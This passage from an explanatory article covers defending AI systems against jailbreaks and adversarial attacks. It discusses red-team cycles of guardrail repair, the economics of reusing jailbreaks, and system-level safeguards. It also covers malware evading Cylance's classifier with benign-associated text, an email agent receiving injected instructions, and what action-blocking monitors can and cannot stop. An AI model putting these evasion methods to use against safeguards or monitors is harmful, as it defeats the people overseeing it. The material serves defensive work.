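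The symmetry no longer holds if attackers know the safe response or have tampered with the training data. In one demonstration, Spelda and Stritecky asked GPT-4o about a result in a research paper. They could predict how the answer would begin when they supplied the paper, and the model gave a wrong answer when they instead added a false hint to the question. They used only a few prompts, so the demonstrations illustrate the idea but are weak evidence for it.

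Attackers also have an easier task than the one in the argument. They can try a prompt, read the reply and try another, without predicting the number of mistakes. The mathematical result concerns the hardest possible sets of responses, and a real model's responses may be much easier to predict. Unpredictability hinders an attacker who gets only a few attempts, which is a good reason for companies to close accounts that keep triggering their filters.

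### Continual search and repair

If no set of guardrails will stay complete, a developer can keep improving the one it has. In Vassilev's proposal, as NIST describes it, red teams constantly look for new adversarial prompts, developers update the guardrails to block them, and organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

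This is sensible advice, although it doesn't depend on the theorem. Vassilev argues that a prompt that defeated the old rules may fail against the new ones, and that the proof doesn't give attackers a way to find another. But the theorem also applies to the updated rules, so it can't be used to determine whether an update has made attacks harder. Developers need to measure that by attacking each new version and rerunning old attacks to check that earlier repairs still work.

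The profit from an attack also depends on how often the attacker can reuse it. Suppose a new jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and brings in $100 from each victim. It loses money with fewer than 100 victims but makes a $90,000 profit with 1,000. Vassilev warns that attackers soon try a weakness found in one company's system on others. Companies that tell each other about weaknesses and fix them quickly can reduce the number of victims, and so the profit. Lower profits matter less to an attacker who wants to cause one disaster and doesn't care about money.

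### Protecting the system around the model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should first look for protection outside the model. Training a model to be robust can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Their comparison starts with an ordinary model that has accuracy *A* and fails under every attack. If a fraction *p* of inputs are attacks, its overall error rate is 1 − *A* + *pA*. A robust model loses *z* in accuracy but is just as accurate under attack as on other inputs, so its error rate is 1 − *A* + *z*. If all errors are equally bad, the robust model is better only when *z* is less than *pA*. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile, even before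 counting the cost of training.

The result changes greatly if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. Under the same equations, a robust model is then the better choice at any accuracy above about 47%. The calculation also uses a fixed share of attacks, although a successful attack tends to attract more. The comparison therefore supports Raff and colleagues' advice for systems that attackers have little reason to target, but not for those where one attack could be disastrous.

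The proposed protections include requiring a credit card to sign up, adding handwritten rules, retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and carefully checking a random sample of its decisions. If the sample contains no attacks, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the share of all decisions that involve attacks. Unlike a test before release, this sample comes from a period when real attackers could use the system. Attacks that reviewers fail to recognise still go uncounted, and the sample can't be used to predict what attackers will do next.

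One of Raff and colleagues' eight cases involved a Chinese government tax system that used facial recognition to approve invoices. Criminals obtained $77 million by impersonating other people with stolen photographs and deepfakes. A more robust face classifier might have helped, but Raff and colleagues recommend having people register in person and receive a cryptographic key for signing invoices. An attacker would then need the key as well as a convincing face.

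In another case, Cylance sold an antivirus program that used machine learning. Researchers took the program apart, found text that it associated with harmless files, and added that text to malicious files to evade detection. Cylance couldn't keep attackers from getting the model, because anyone could buy the product. Raff and colleagues accept that a robust model was one of the few workable defences here. They also recommend considering robust models for governments, banks and other attractive targets, and for companies whose models become part of other companies' products.

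Safeguards outside the model can strictly limit what an AI agent may do. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on listed actions exactly if it sees every action and can stop it. For example, a company could use ordinary code to block its email assistant from writing to anyone outside the company. That rule would hold whatever instructions an attacker hid in a message, as long as the assistant had no other way to send information and could not change the code. The rule would not stop the assistant from sending a colleague a false invoice, because the harm would be in what the email said.
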